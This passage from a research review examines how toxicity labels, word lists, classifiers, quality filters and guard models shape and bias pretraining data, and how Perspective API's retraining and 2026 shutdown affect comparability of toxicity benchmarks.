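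Even with this low bar, the majority of raters disagreed with an in-house expert on about a third of these deliberately provocative conversations. The majority said safe and the expert said unsafe in 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. The label for these conversations therefore depends on whether the developer asks the expert or the crowd. Majority voting itself may account for part of the gap, since a conversation that 45% of raters consider unsafe still gets the label "safe".

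### How much do demographics explain?

Recent studies suggest that demographic traits explain little of the difference between individual ratings. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, analysed three datasets in which many people had rated each text. No single trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labelled the same text, and in DICES the maximum was 1.7%. Two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

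Group membership can change a comment's label even when it explains little of the variation in ratings. Suppose two equally large groups rate a comment, and 37.5% of one and 62.5% of the other call it toxic. The variance between the groups is 0.125², or about 0.016, and the total variance of a yes-no answer with an overall rate of one half is 0.25. Group membership explains only about 6% of the variation, but the two groups would give the comment opposite majority labels.

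This is also why the effect is easier to see in averages. If individual quirks add variance $\sigma^2$ to each person's rating, they add only $\sigma^2/n$ to the average of $n$ people's ratings, while the difference between the groups stays the same size. When Wang and colleagues gave language models the annotators' demographic details, the models hardly improved at predicting individual ratings. They did get better at predicting a text's average rating. With prompting alone, the mean squared error fell from 0.191 to 0.128 when the models also reasoned about how the details might matter.

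Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, used a statistical model that allows for some annotators being generally stricter than others. In two of their four datasets, no annotator trait had a clear effect on its own. Combinations of trait and wording mattered more. In one dataset, for example, hateful words affected the ratings of older annotators more than those of younger ones.

In samples from Kumar and colleagues' data, the only annotator characteristics with a consistent effect of their own were whether the person was happy to see the comment and whether they wanted it removed. This is weak evidence against an effect of religion or sexuality. If religious annotators find a comment more toxic and therefore want it removed, religion will add little to a model that already includes the wish to remove it. The method also shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero.

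Other analyses find a larger role for demographics. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports that demographics, especially age, strongly predict ratings in the data from Kumar and colleagues but only weakly in DICES. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) studied polarisation, in which ratings form separate clusters instead of spreading around one value. They found that gender and race consistently explained some of the polarisation across four datasets. They also show why pooling ratings across comments can hide such a split. If women find one comment toxic and men find another toxic, each gender's pooled ratings contain both high and low scores, so the two sets look alike.

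### A personal view or a fixed rule

How much annotators disagree also depends on what the developer asks them to do. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive annotation, which asks people for their own view, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply a rule whether or not they agree with it. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

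| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (short definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |

A short definition did not increase agreement. Annotators given the definition disagreed about much the same tweets as annotators asked for their personal view, which suggests that both groups relied on their own opinions.

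Descriptive labels can support a claim about what readers think, such as "seven in ten would find this toxic", but only if the annotators represent those readers. Röttger and colleagues estimate that this takes dozens or hundreds of annotators per text. Prescriptive labels can be used to train a filter that applies one policy consistently, and outsiders can read the policy and object to it. However, these labels cannot show that the public agrees with the policy, and high agreement among annotators does not make the policy a good one. If researchers collect labels without choosing between the two approaches, the labels are unreliable for either purpose.

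### Perspective's definition and its labels

Perspective's labels have a related problem. The published definition requires a toxic comment both to be rude and to drive people away, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that the annotation scheme requires only one of the two. A comment that meets just one condition, whichever it is, is therefore toxic under the annotation scheme but not under the definition.

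| | Likely to make people leave | Unlikely to make people leave |
|---|---|---|
| Rude | Toxic under both | Toxic only under the annotation scheme |
| Not rude | Toxic only under the annotation scheme | Toxic under neither |

Two football fans who enjoy trading insults are rude but not off-putting to each other, and a courteous argument that immigrants are inferior could be off-putting without being rude. If 6 comments in 100 are both rude and off-putting, 10 are only rude and 4 are only off-putting, then 6 are toxic under the definition, which requires both conditions, and 20 are toxic under the annotation scheme, which requires only one.

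The top right cell may contain many examples. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic content from social media feeds reduced the time people spent on them, so at least some of that content was keeping readers engaged. The second condition also requires annotators to predict other people's behaviour, rather than give their own view or apply a rule that they can check against the text. Jigsaw staff have also used the stricter wording, with both conditions, in the task for the study by Goyal and colleagues. Labels from the two tasks are not interchangeable, even though both are called "toxicity".

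### The missing conversation

Annotators often see a comment without the conversation around it. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) presents a dataset of Reddit comments in six languages that keeps each comment in its thread. In one example, a commenter asks why a foreigner should tell another country how it should be run. In isolation, this is a general question about politics, but the thread is about Ukrainian refugees who joined a Pride parade in Poland, and the same person had earlier objected to their taking part. Annotators who saw this context read the question as an attack on the refugees.

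Context can also make a harsh comment look milder, for instance if the comment quotes an insult to object to it. Information about the speaker matters too, as Dorn and colleagues found with slurs. ToxiREX cannot show how often a thread changes a label, because nobody labelled the same comments without their threads.

Annotators also disagreed when they could see the thread. Three annotators per language judged whether each comment might be toxic, and their agreement (kappa) averaged 0.42, ranging from 0.32 in German and Dutch to 0.60 in Turkish. A thread gives evidence of what the author meant, but annotators can still interpret it differently.

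### Is disagreement noise or information?

On one view, disagreement between annotators is measurement error. Annotators misread comments, rush or lack clear instructions, and better guidelines and quality checks reduce the disagreement. The rise in agreement (kappa) from 0.15 to 0.78 in Röttger and colleagues' experiment supports this view, as does the need to remove 19 raters from DICES. A company enforcing one policy also has good reason to want its annotators to agree.

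The opposing view is that people disagree because they understand toxicity differently. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, concludes that in many subjective tasks disagreement reflects real differences in interpretation rather than mistakes. On this view, people who write detailed guidelines decide the contested questions in advance, such as whether a reclaimed slur counts as toxic, and agreement between annotators shows only that they followed those decisions.

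Both kinds of disagreement can occur in one dataset. Schouten and colleagues asked the annotators of 47 English comments to review how their interpretations differed. The annotators attributed the disagreement purely to error in 2% to 21% of comments, depending on the question. In many others, they decided that the different answers were all correct or that each rested on a valid reading. But people may judge their own mistakes generously, and the annotators had already agreed on the basic questions about these comments, including whether each was potentially toxic.

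The finding that demographics explain little does not settle the dispute, because two people of the same age, race and gender can hold different but stable views about swearing. Having the same annotators relabel the same comments some weeks later would help to separate stable views from noise, since a stable view should produce the same answer, while a slip or a passing mood often would not. Maurer and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not account for this consistency.

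## Do different filters remove the same text, and whose text disappears?

Filters made from different word lists, or from labels by different annotators, may delete very different pages even if their developers all meant to remove toxic text. Someone who knows only that a developer filtered for toxicity would then not know which text was removed or whose it was.

### The word list behind C4

The best-documented early example is C4, a corpus of English web pages that Google researchers made from an April 2019 Common Crawl archive and used to train a model called T5. They deleted every page containing any entry on a public list of obscene words. The list's compilers originally made it to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, and it includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs.

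*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version built without the word list. The list had removed 8% of the pages but 21% of the text (42 billion of 198 billion tokens), so the deleted pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the surviving ones about 430. Subject matter may explain some of this difference, but a rule that deletes a page for a single match is also more likely to remove longer pages. If one word in 10,000 is on the list, a 430-word page has a 4% chance of containing at least one listed word, and a 1,400-word page has a 13% chance. The German filter in *From Data to Device* discards a text only if obscenities exceed one word in 200, so it would keep a 1,400-word page with up to seven obscenities.

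The researchers sorted 100,000 of the pages removed by the list into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, law, politics, religion and infant care. Of the identity words the researchers checked, those for sexual orientations had the strongest link with removal, ahead of words for race and ethnicity. In a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", the researchers judged 22% and 36% respectively to be inoffensive or non-sexual, and several of these discussed same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sample was the kind of page the list was meant to remove.

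The differences between dialects were larger. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in white-aligned English. As in the studies of tweets, a model estimated each page's dialect. If it relied on swearwords to do so, the measured gap would be exaggerated.

Even so, the list cannot be the main reason why C4 contains so little African American English. Pages in the dialect make up 0.07% of the finished corpus, and restoring the 42% that the list deleted would raise that share only to about 0.11%. C4's other filters may have removed more, including one that kept a page only if a language detector gave it at least a 99% probability of being in English. The dialect may also be rare on ordinary web pages.

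The list also affected T5's vocabulary. The developers derived the model's English tokens from the filtered pages, so T5 has no token for "sex" and splits the word into "s" and "ex".

### Seven filters on the same pages

Later developers have used many other methods. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English-language models and sorted the methods into eight types, including word lists, toxicity classifiers and selecting only trusted sources. They found no description of a method for ten models, among them GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. They also found that developers had become less open. C4's developers published scripts for recreating the corpus, whereas Google disclosed little more in its Gemma report than that it used rules and classifiers.

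The researchers then ran seven filters on the same five samples, each containing about 103,000 English pages from an August 2024 Common Crawl archive. They compared only text that mentions people listed in Wikidata, a public database, so they could look up each person's gender and origin. "Post-colonial" is their term for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

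| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| HateBase, a list of slurs | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective (threshold 0.8) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| FastText classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check (threshold 0.8) | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
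| Similarity to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The FastText classifier was trained on comments Jigsaw collected and is best known for cleaning Dolma, an open training corpus. The last two rows show quality filters, which keep pages that resemble a reference collection.

Both word lists and two of the three toxicity classifiers removed a larger share of women's mentions than of men's. The third classifier, Perspective, showed almost no gap, but it removed only about six mentions of post-colonial women per sample, which is too few to reveal a gap. Pornography accounts for part of the difference. Among Western women in the removed sentences, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common in the samples as a whole. The researchers acknowledge that removing such text isn't necessarily harmful. Their figures cover only people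 who are mentioned in the text and prominent enough to be in Wikidata, not the people who wrote it.

The two word lists matched different terms. The most frequent matches for C4's list were "dick" (also a man's name), "sex" and "porn". For HateBase they were "slave", "married to" and "blacks", so a filter using HateBase would delete a lot of writing about history and some news about weddings.

The classifiers differed too, with Perspective flagging 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and FastText 2,649. Profanity-check also flagged 90% of Perspective's sentences, so Perspective at this threshold behaves much like a more selective version of profanity-check. Profanity-check and FastText differ in more than selectivity. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of FastText's sentences, or about 950, although it flagged enough sentences overall to cover 81% of them. Together the two classifiers flagged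 roughly 3,850 sentences and agreed on a quarter of those. A developer who replaced one with the other could describe the filtering step in the same words but would delete mostly different text.

Quality filters removed far more text than any toxicity filter, but they could not replace one because they kept most of the sentences that a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged. The filter based on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and more than 90% of the flagged ones. The filter based on Reddit links kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones, so it reduced the amount of flagged text but increased its share of the remaining text. If 1% of sentences were flagged before this filter was applied, about 1.3% of the remaining sentences would be flagged.

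### Quality filters and the pages they prefer

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) offers a likely explanation for that increase. The researchers collected 10.3 million websites, extracted each owner's interests, occupation and location from the site's "about" page, and ran ten filters on another page from the site. Six of the filters measured quality and four detected English. One quality filter scored pages by how closely they resembled text linked from Reddit. Discarding the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages removed 20% of those from real-estate sites, and keeping only the highest-scoring 10% retained 32% of those from news and media sites. Property listings rarely contain insults, while news pages quote abuse and describe violence, so a filter that keeps more news and fewer property listings could well raise the share of flagged sentences.

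The filters also score some people's pages higher than others'. One modelled on GPT-3's filter, which scores pages by their resemblance to a mixture of Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages, put 33% of home inspectors' pages in its bottom tenth and 38% of news correspondents' pages in its top tenth. Across occupations, pages by people in less prestigious jobs scored slightly lower. Nearly all the filters scored individuals' pages higher than organisations', even within the same topic. The researchers had expected the opposite because organisations can afford editors, but organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive.

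Quality filters can disagree even when they share a reference collection. Lucy and colleagues built two from Wikipedia, one a classifier and the other a measure of how predictable a text is to a model trained on Wikipedia. The correlation between their average scores for 50 topics was only 0.38. The four English detectors agreed much more closely, with an average correlation of 0.87, but they gave low scores to pages from Asia, partly because these pages often mix languages or contain local names that the detectors don't recognise as English. One detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. The gap for Asia remained after the researchers allowed for topic and length.

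*AboutMe* does not cover toxicity filters, race or gender. Veloso and colleagues come closer to comparing quality and toxicity filters on minority language. They measured how well a small model trained on Dolma predicted example sentences for each queer slang term, in bits per byte (higher is worse), and compared the results with the scores that Dolma's own filters gave the sentences. Toxicity scores had no significant correlation with bits per byte, but quality scores had a negative one, meaning that the model was worse at predicting terms whose sentences scored lower. (Their discussion gives the opposite direction, but the negative correlation they report implies this one.) The researchers suggest that quality filters, rather than toxicity classifiers, may keep queer slang out of training data.

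Two measurements are consistent with this suggestion. Dolma's toxicity classifier marked only 7.8% of the harmless slang sentences as toxic at a threshold of 0.5, and in the seven-filter comparison quality filters removed at least ten times as much text as any classifier. But the evidence is a correlation in a single one-billion-parameter model. Informal, elliptical sentences may score low on quality and also be hard for any model to predict, regardless of how its training data was filtered. Training two models on the same crawl, one with the quality filter and one without, would distinguish between these explanations. The result may also not apply to other toxicity classifiers, since HateBERT trained on ToxiGen marked 31% of the same sentences as toxic.

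### Do guard models agree with the filters?

A guard model processes whole sentences and follows a written policy, so it might correct the errors of a word list. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, compared four filters with three guard models of similar size: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and the academic model MD-Judge. The filters were C4's word list, HateBase, Dolma's FastText classifier, and HateBERT without the ToxiGen training. The table gives the agreement (kappa) between pairs of systems.

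| | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 3 | – | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| MD-Judge | 0.34 | – | 0.60 |

The other three filters agreed only weakly with any guard model, so MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed more with a list of mostly sexual words than with Llama Guard. A sentence containing "porn" will often also break a policy on sexual content, so this agreement doesn't mean that the two models work like word lists. The sample also overrepresents such sentences. At least one filter had flagged more than a fifth of it, far above the rate in ordinary web text, and kappa depends on how common flagged cases are.

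The guard models also flagged as unsafe between 1.5% and 4.2% of 257,210 sentences that had passed every filter, depending on the model. Over two-thirds of Llama Guard's flags concerned intellectual property or privacy, which the filters are not designed to detect, so this disagreement is about what counts as harm. Three-quarters of MD-Judge's flags, covering 2,948 sentences, concerned toxicity and the representation of groups. These sentences may be hostile text that the filters missed, but they may also be false positives.

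Stranisci and colleagues then compared how often each system flagged sentences that mention different groups. The table shows the percentage of sentences flagged. It leaves out HateBERT, which flagged less than 1% for every group shown.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Western Europe | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 99.3 |
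| HateBase | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 15.1 | 0.2 |
| FastText classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 29.0 | 8.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 6.5 | 95.9 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 26.9 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 37.9 | 98.7 |

The paper concludes that all the systems flag marginalised groups too often, but the results in the table are more mixed. C4's list and the three guard models flagged transgender mentions 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as cisgender ones, whereas HateBase and the FastText classifier flagged transgender mentions slightly less often. The figures for Central America are so extreme that they may reflect near-identical text from a few pornographic sites rather than writing about the region in general.

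A more serious problem is that the researchers calculated these percentages only from sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. So the percentages are not removal rates, and they can rank two groups in the wrong order. Suppose 10,000 sentences mention group X and 10,000 mention group Y. At least one filter flags 100 of the sentences about X, and the word list flags 75 of those. For Y, at least one filter flags 400, and the word list flags 200 of those. The study's method would give 75% for X and 50% for Y, but the word list would remove 0.75% of all sentences about X and 2% of all sentences about Y.

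The 2025 comparison calculated the removal rate for women from all mentions of them and found a gap in the same direction, so that result is better supported. Neither study reports what share of all sentences mentioning transgender people was removed.

Two linguistics students, a man and a woman, also read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged and 91.3% of those that a guard model had flagged. For example, the FastText classifier had flagged a sentence about scraping a wart to examine it, and one student objected that removing the sentence would deprive people of health information.

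These percentages do not estimate how often a filter is wrong. The researchers deliberately oversampled sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the clearest abuse, which most systems would flag, is probably underrepresented. The students also judged whether keeping a sentence would do more harm than deleting it, so they could find a sentence toxic and still want a model to learn from it. They gave the same answer on 85% of the sentences, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46. The decision was hard. For example, they marked some advertisements for sexual services for removal because the ads treat sex workers as commodities, but wanted to keep others because deleting them would make sex workers less visible.

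### Removing a fixed share: the Apertus filter

Few developers describe a current toxicity filter in enough detail to analyse it. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) does so for the Swiss model Apertus, from labelled examples to final rule. Apertus's developers started with texts labelled for five kinds of harm: bias about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and ability, plus violence and abuse. Toxic examples were scarce, so they counted a text as toxic if it scored above zero on any of the five. For Chinese, they added comments labelled for sexism. They trained classifiers on these examples, and the filter removes the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language.

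Because the percentage is fixed, the filter removes different amounts of harmful text in different languages. Suppose 2% of documents in language A and 10% in language B are toxic, and both classifiers rank every toxic document above every harmless one.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Toxic documents before filtering | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Documents removed | 50,000 | 50,000 |
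| Harmless documents removed | 30,000 | 0 |
| Toxic documents left | 0 | 50,000 |
| Toxic share after filtering | 0% | 5.3% |

In language A, the filter has to delete 30,000 harmless documents to reach its quota. If the classifier has learned to associate a dialect or an identity word with toxicity, the filter will delete harmless documents containing it before other harmless documents. In language B, half the toxic documents remain. Real classifiers make mistakes, so both problems would normally occur in both languages, and a language with a weaker classifier would lose more harmless text for every toxic document removed.

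The problem with a fixed threshold is that Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained each classifier separately, on different examples, so a score of 0.8 in Polish may not mean the same as 0.8 in Portuguese. Removing a set percentage in each language avoids comparing scores between languages. To remove a similar amount of harm in each language, the developers would need to have people label a random sample of documents per language, then estimate how many are toxic at each score and set each cutoff accordingly.

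The filter also covers less of the data than the 5% rule suggests. It has classifiers for only nine languages, eight of them European, while the training data include 1,811. The developers also exempted mathematics, code and two collections of educational web pages, reasoning that the restricted subject matter or the educational selection had already filtered them. One of those collections, FineWeb-Edu, supplied the general English web text for the first third of the larger model's training, so the English toxicity classifier had no effect on that text. Selecting for educational value may well remove more abuse than the quality filters that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested, but their results are a reason to measure whether it does.

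Because the developers released the classifiers, outsiders can check how the rule affects particular groups. They could score a random sample of web pages to find the cutoff for the top 5%, then see how much harmless African American English or queer slang scores above it. For the Portuguese models in *Tucano 2 Cool*, they can read the flagged documents, which the developers set aside instead of deleting.

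## What happens when the measuring tool changes, or both filters the data and grades the model?

Anyone can download the Apertus classifiers and get the same scores years from now. But Perspective runs on Google's servers, and Jigsaw has retrained it repeatedly without letting users call earlier versions. Perspective scores from different years can therefore come from different classifiers.

### The same sentences, scored again

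Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring the RealToxicityPrompts sentences with Perspective in February 2023. The published scores, which date from before September 2020, classed 21,744 prompts as toxic, compared with 11,676 under the new scores. The paper reports a 49% drop, although these counts imply 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. Gehman and colleagues had spread the full sentences evenly over the toxicity scale, but the new scores clustered at the low end.

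| Toxicity score | Sentences in 2020 | Sentences in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

Some of the changes corrected obvious mistakes. Pozzobon and colleagues list the sentence "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club", whose toxicity score fell from 0.87 to 0.01. The older version presumably scored it high because of the first word, which means "cement" in Indonesian. The score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. The newer version also detected swearwords that the older one had missed, many of them in unusual spellings or compounds.

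The fall overstates how much more lenient Perspective had become on ordinary text. Gehman and colleagues chose a quarter of the sentences because the old version scored them at 0.75 or more. High scores are rare on the web, so this group included many of the old version's false alarms, and any later version with different faults would have given them lower scores.

### A leaderboard that changed without new models

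HELM, Stanford's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, is a public benchmark that adds models over time. To measure toxicity, it collected five continuations of each of 1,000 prompts from every model, scored them with Perspective and kept the scores. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored continuations in April 2023, HELM had been running for about six months and covered 37 models. Thirteen models got a new value on HELM's main toxicity metric, the share of continuations that count as toxic, which led to 24 changes of rank. The table shows four of the models, with the least toxic ranked first.

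| Model | Toxic share before | Toxic share after | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-curie-001 | 0.107 | 0.090 | 35 | 23 |
| OpenAI text-babbage-001 | 0.104 | 0.095 | 32 | 27 |
| Anthropic's model | 0.093 | 0.095 | 26 | 31 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-002 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 31 | 34 |

The last model dropped three places although its value stayed the same to three decimals. Ranks moved easily because the values are close together. After rescoring, 17th and 34th place differed by only 0.018. Larger differences persisted, and Cohere's models, several with toxic shares near 0.02, stayed among the ten least toxic. If two data mixtures differed by a few thousandths, a new version of the measuring tool could easily change which one ranked as less toxic, as happened with models in the middle of this table, but a fivefold difference would probably remain.

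HELM's figures would not match those of other papers even if Perspective had never changed. HELM used five continuations per prompt, while the metrics Gehman and colleagues defined use 25. HELM also counted identical toxic continuations only once but still divided by five, so a model that wrote the same insult five times would get a toxic share of 20% instead of 100%.

### Why old baselines favour new methods

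Many papers copy their baselines, the earlier results they compare a new method with, from previous publications to avoid rerunning the older methods. Suppose Perspective gave an old method's texts an average toxicity score of 0.40 in 2021 and would give the same texts 0.30 today. A new method whose texts are equally toxic would also score 0.30 today. If its developers compare that score with the published 0.40, they will report a 25% reduction in toxicity that comes entirely from the retraining of Perspective. The error favors new methods only because later versions of Perspective have tended to give lower scores, and a stricter version would have put new methods at a disadvantage.

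This can happen quickly, as it did with UDDIA, a detoxification method that adjusts a model's word choices as it generates text. The 2022 UDDIA paper took its baselines from the 2021 paper on DExperts, another detoxification method. A few months after the UDDIA paper was published, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored UDDIA's texts, and their expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. Nobody had selected these texts for their high scores, so the fall is better evidence than the RealToxicityPrompts counts that Perspective had started giving lower scores.

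Rescoring all six methods in the comparison changed their relative positions less than their scores. On expected maximum toxicity, UDDIA's relative position worsened by 11% of the gap between the best and worst methods, and on the two other metrics it barely changed. The position of DAPT, which continues a model's training on selected non-toxic text, changed the most, improving by 15% to 28% of that gap depending on the metric. A developer who relied on the published scores to choose between better training data and adjustments to the output would therefore have underrated the data option.

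Mixing versions of the scoring tool within one experiment causes a subtler error. Benchmarks report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. Most researchers sort the prompts by their published scores but generate new scores for the continuations. Pozzobon and colleagues found that this made models look less toxic than when the prompts were rescored too, especially on toxic prompts.

Suppose a model's continuations have an average toxicity score of 0.7 after 10,000 openly toxic prompts, 0.5 after 10,000 borderline ones and 0.3 after 77,000 harmless ones. If the borderline prompts count as toxic under the old scores, the averages are 0.60 for toxic prompts and 0.30 for non-toxic ones. If they count as non-toxic under the new scores, the averages rise to 0.70 and 0.32, even though the continuations haven't changed.

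Users had little warning of these changes. Conversation AI, the project behind Perspective, ran a mailing list announcing added and withdrawn models. But Jigsaw told subscribers it could not announce every update, and Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain the fall in UDDIA's scores. They recommend that researchers publish their models' outputs with the date of scoring, and that anyone comparing methods rescore all the texts at the same time.

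### One tool as filter and judge

Rescoring can reveal a change of version, but not an error shared by the data filter and the tool that grades the model. A developer who filters with Perspective would delete a page made up of sentences like "I saw his ass yesterday", the harmless African American English example from Sap and colleagues. The model then trains on fewer such sentences and writes fewer. When a researcher scores the model's output with Perspective, it flags less and the toxicity score falls. The researcher sees an improvement and has no reason to check whether the filter deleted harmless text.

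A made-up example shows how this affects the choice of a data mixture. Suppose 2% of pages are toxic and Perspective flags all of them. It also mistakenly flags another 3%, which are harmless pages in the dialect. Suppose also that each model writes toxic text and dialect in the same proportions as its training data.

| Share of the model's output | Unfiltered data | Filtered by Perspective | Filtered by people who know the dialect |
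|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmless dialect that Perspective flags | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Total flagged by Perspective | 5% | 0% | 3% |

Both filters remove all the toxic text. The Perspective filter looks better than the accurate one when Perspective does the grading, because it also removes harmless text that Perspective would have flagged. Three of the five points of apparent improvement come from removing harmless text written in dialect.

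Abuse that the tool misses stays hidden in the same way. If Perspective gives a low score to a politely worded racist page, the page stays in the training data, and Perspective also gives low scores to similar sentences in the model's output.

Real models do not copy their training data in exact proportions. A fall in the score is still evidence of less toxic output where Perspective's ratings match those of informed readers, as they do for most open abuse. But researchers cannot tell from the score alone how much of the fall comes from such cases. To find out, they need a check that does not depend on Perspective, such as labels from readers who know the dialect or a test of how well the model predicts harmless text written in it.

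Perspective has a limit of 501 characters, or about 80 English words. Hartmann and colleagues say the published documentation omits this limit. Because of it, Perspective can miss abuse late in a long page when filtering data, or late in a long answer when grading a model. The 20-token continuations in RealToxicityPrompts are too short to be affected, but the limit can matter for a 300-word chatbot answer.

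The usual threshold for calling a model's output toxic is 0.5. But the scores are normalised on a collection that is half toxic, so under the assumptions of the calculation in the opening section, a text that scores exactly 0.5 is no more likely to be toxic than one picked at random from the corpus.

The loop can also include the method used to make a model less toxic. DExperts steers a model towards words favoured by a second model trained on non-toxic comments, and away from words favoured by a third trained on toxic ones. The comments come from a dataset that Jigsaw released. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) applied DExperts to a small version of GPT-2 and scored the results with Perspective. DExperts reduced the share of continuations of non-toxic prompts that scored above 0.5 from about 4.2% to zero.

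Surana and colleagues then used prompts from ToxiGen, which are meant to draw out hate without slurs, and 98.5% of the continuations still counted as safe. They interpret the 1.5-point drop as a weakness of DExperts against implicit hate. The weakness could be much larger, because Perspective tends to miss implicit hate.

How often researchers use Perspective both to filter a model's training data and to evaluate that model is unknown. The review by Hartmann and colleagues assigns each paper to one category, so a paper that did both appears only once. Besides the 29 papers on filtering and 61 on evaluation, the review counted 83 that tested Perspective against other classifiers, 50 that measured online discussion and 18 that criticised the tool. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for a self-reinforcing loop is qualitative.

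Grading a model with a different classifier from the one that filtered its data does not always provide an independent check. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on datasets from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it shares Jigsaw's definition of toxicity and probably some of Perspective's errors. OpenAI's moderation service has different categories, but users call it by a name that always points to the latest model, so, like Perspective, it can change without notice.

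### The case for Perspective

Researchers had good reasons to use Perspective. It was free, usually returned a score within a tenth of a second, and covered 18 languages. A shared tool also gave different studies a common scale, however imperfect. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective outperformed academic hate speech classifiers on a representative sample of one day's tweets, although it did poorly in absolute terms. A researcher who chose an academic classifier to avoid Perspective's faults might have ended up with worse measurements.

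Jigsaw also published more than most companies do. Its *Research* page describes public datasets, papers, open code and a competition based on about two million news-site comments. Outsiders learned from Jigsaw's researchers that "I am a gay man" once scored as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues warn that the many faults they list do not make Perspective worse than closed competitors, which outsiders cannot examine as closely.

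### What the closure ends and what the archive keeps

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the service will run until 31 December 2026 and that Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. It gives falling demand for a standalone product as one reason for the closure. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or higher usage limits in February 2026, so a team that started a large rescoring project after that was limited to the access it already had.

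After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to follow the advice to rescore old and new texts together with it. A researcher who trains a model on a new data mixture in 2027 will need another scoring tool, and its results will not be comparable with the published Perspective scores of older models. The researcher can rescore the older models with the new tool only if their developers released the models or their generated texts. Otherwise, no one can check the published scores.

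To limit the loss, Hartmann and colleagues scored 77 public datasets between May and August 2026 and released the results. The archive holds scores on six attributes for 5,897,618 texts, 95.7% of those they submitted. Most failures were in languages that Perspective does not support, such as Turkish and Finnish. RealToxicityPrompts is in the archive, and the 2023 scores are available in Cohere Labs' *black-box-api-challenges*, so researchers can compare scores for the same prompts from 2020, 2023 and 2026. They can also run a new classifier on the archived datasets and see where its scores differ from Perspective's. Because the archive includes HateCheck and the template sentences by Dixon and colleagues, they can make this comparison on sentences that differ only in an identity word.

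The archive only has scores for the sentences already in it, so it cannot be used to score the output of future models. It also cannot be used to recover the versions of Perspective that produced the scores in earlier papers. Even the 2026 scores may come from more than one version, since the scoring took 14 weeks. Perspective does not show users which version is running, so Hartmann and colleagues recorded the time of each query instead.

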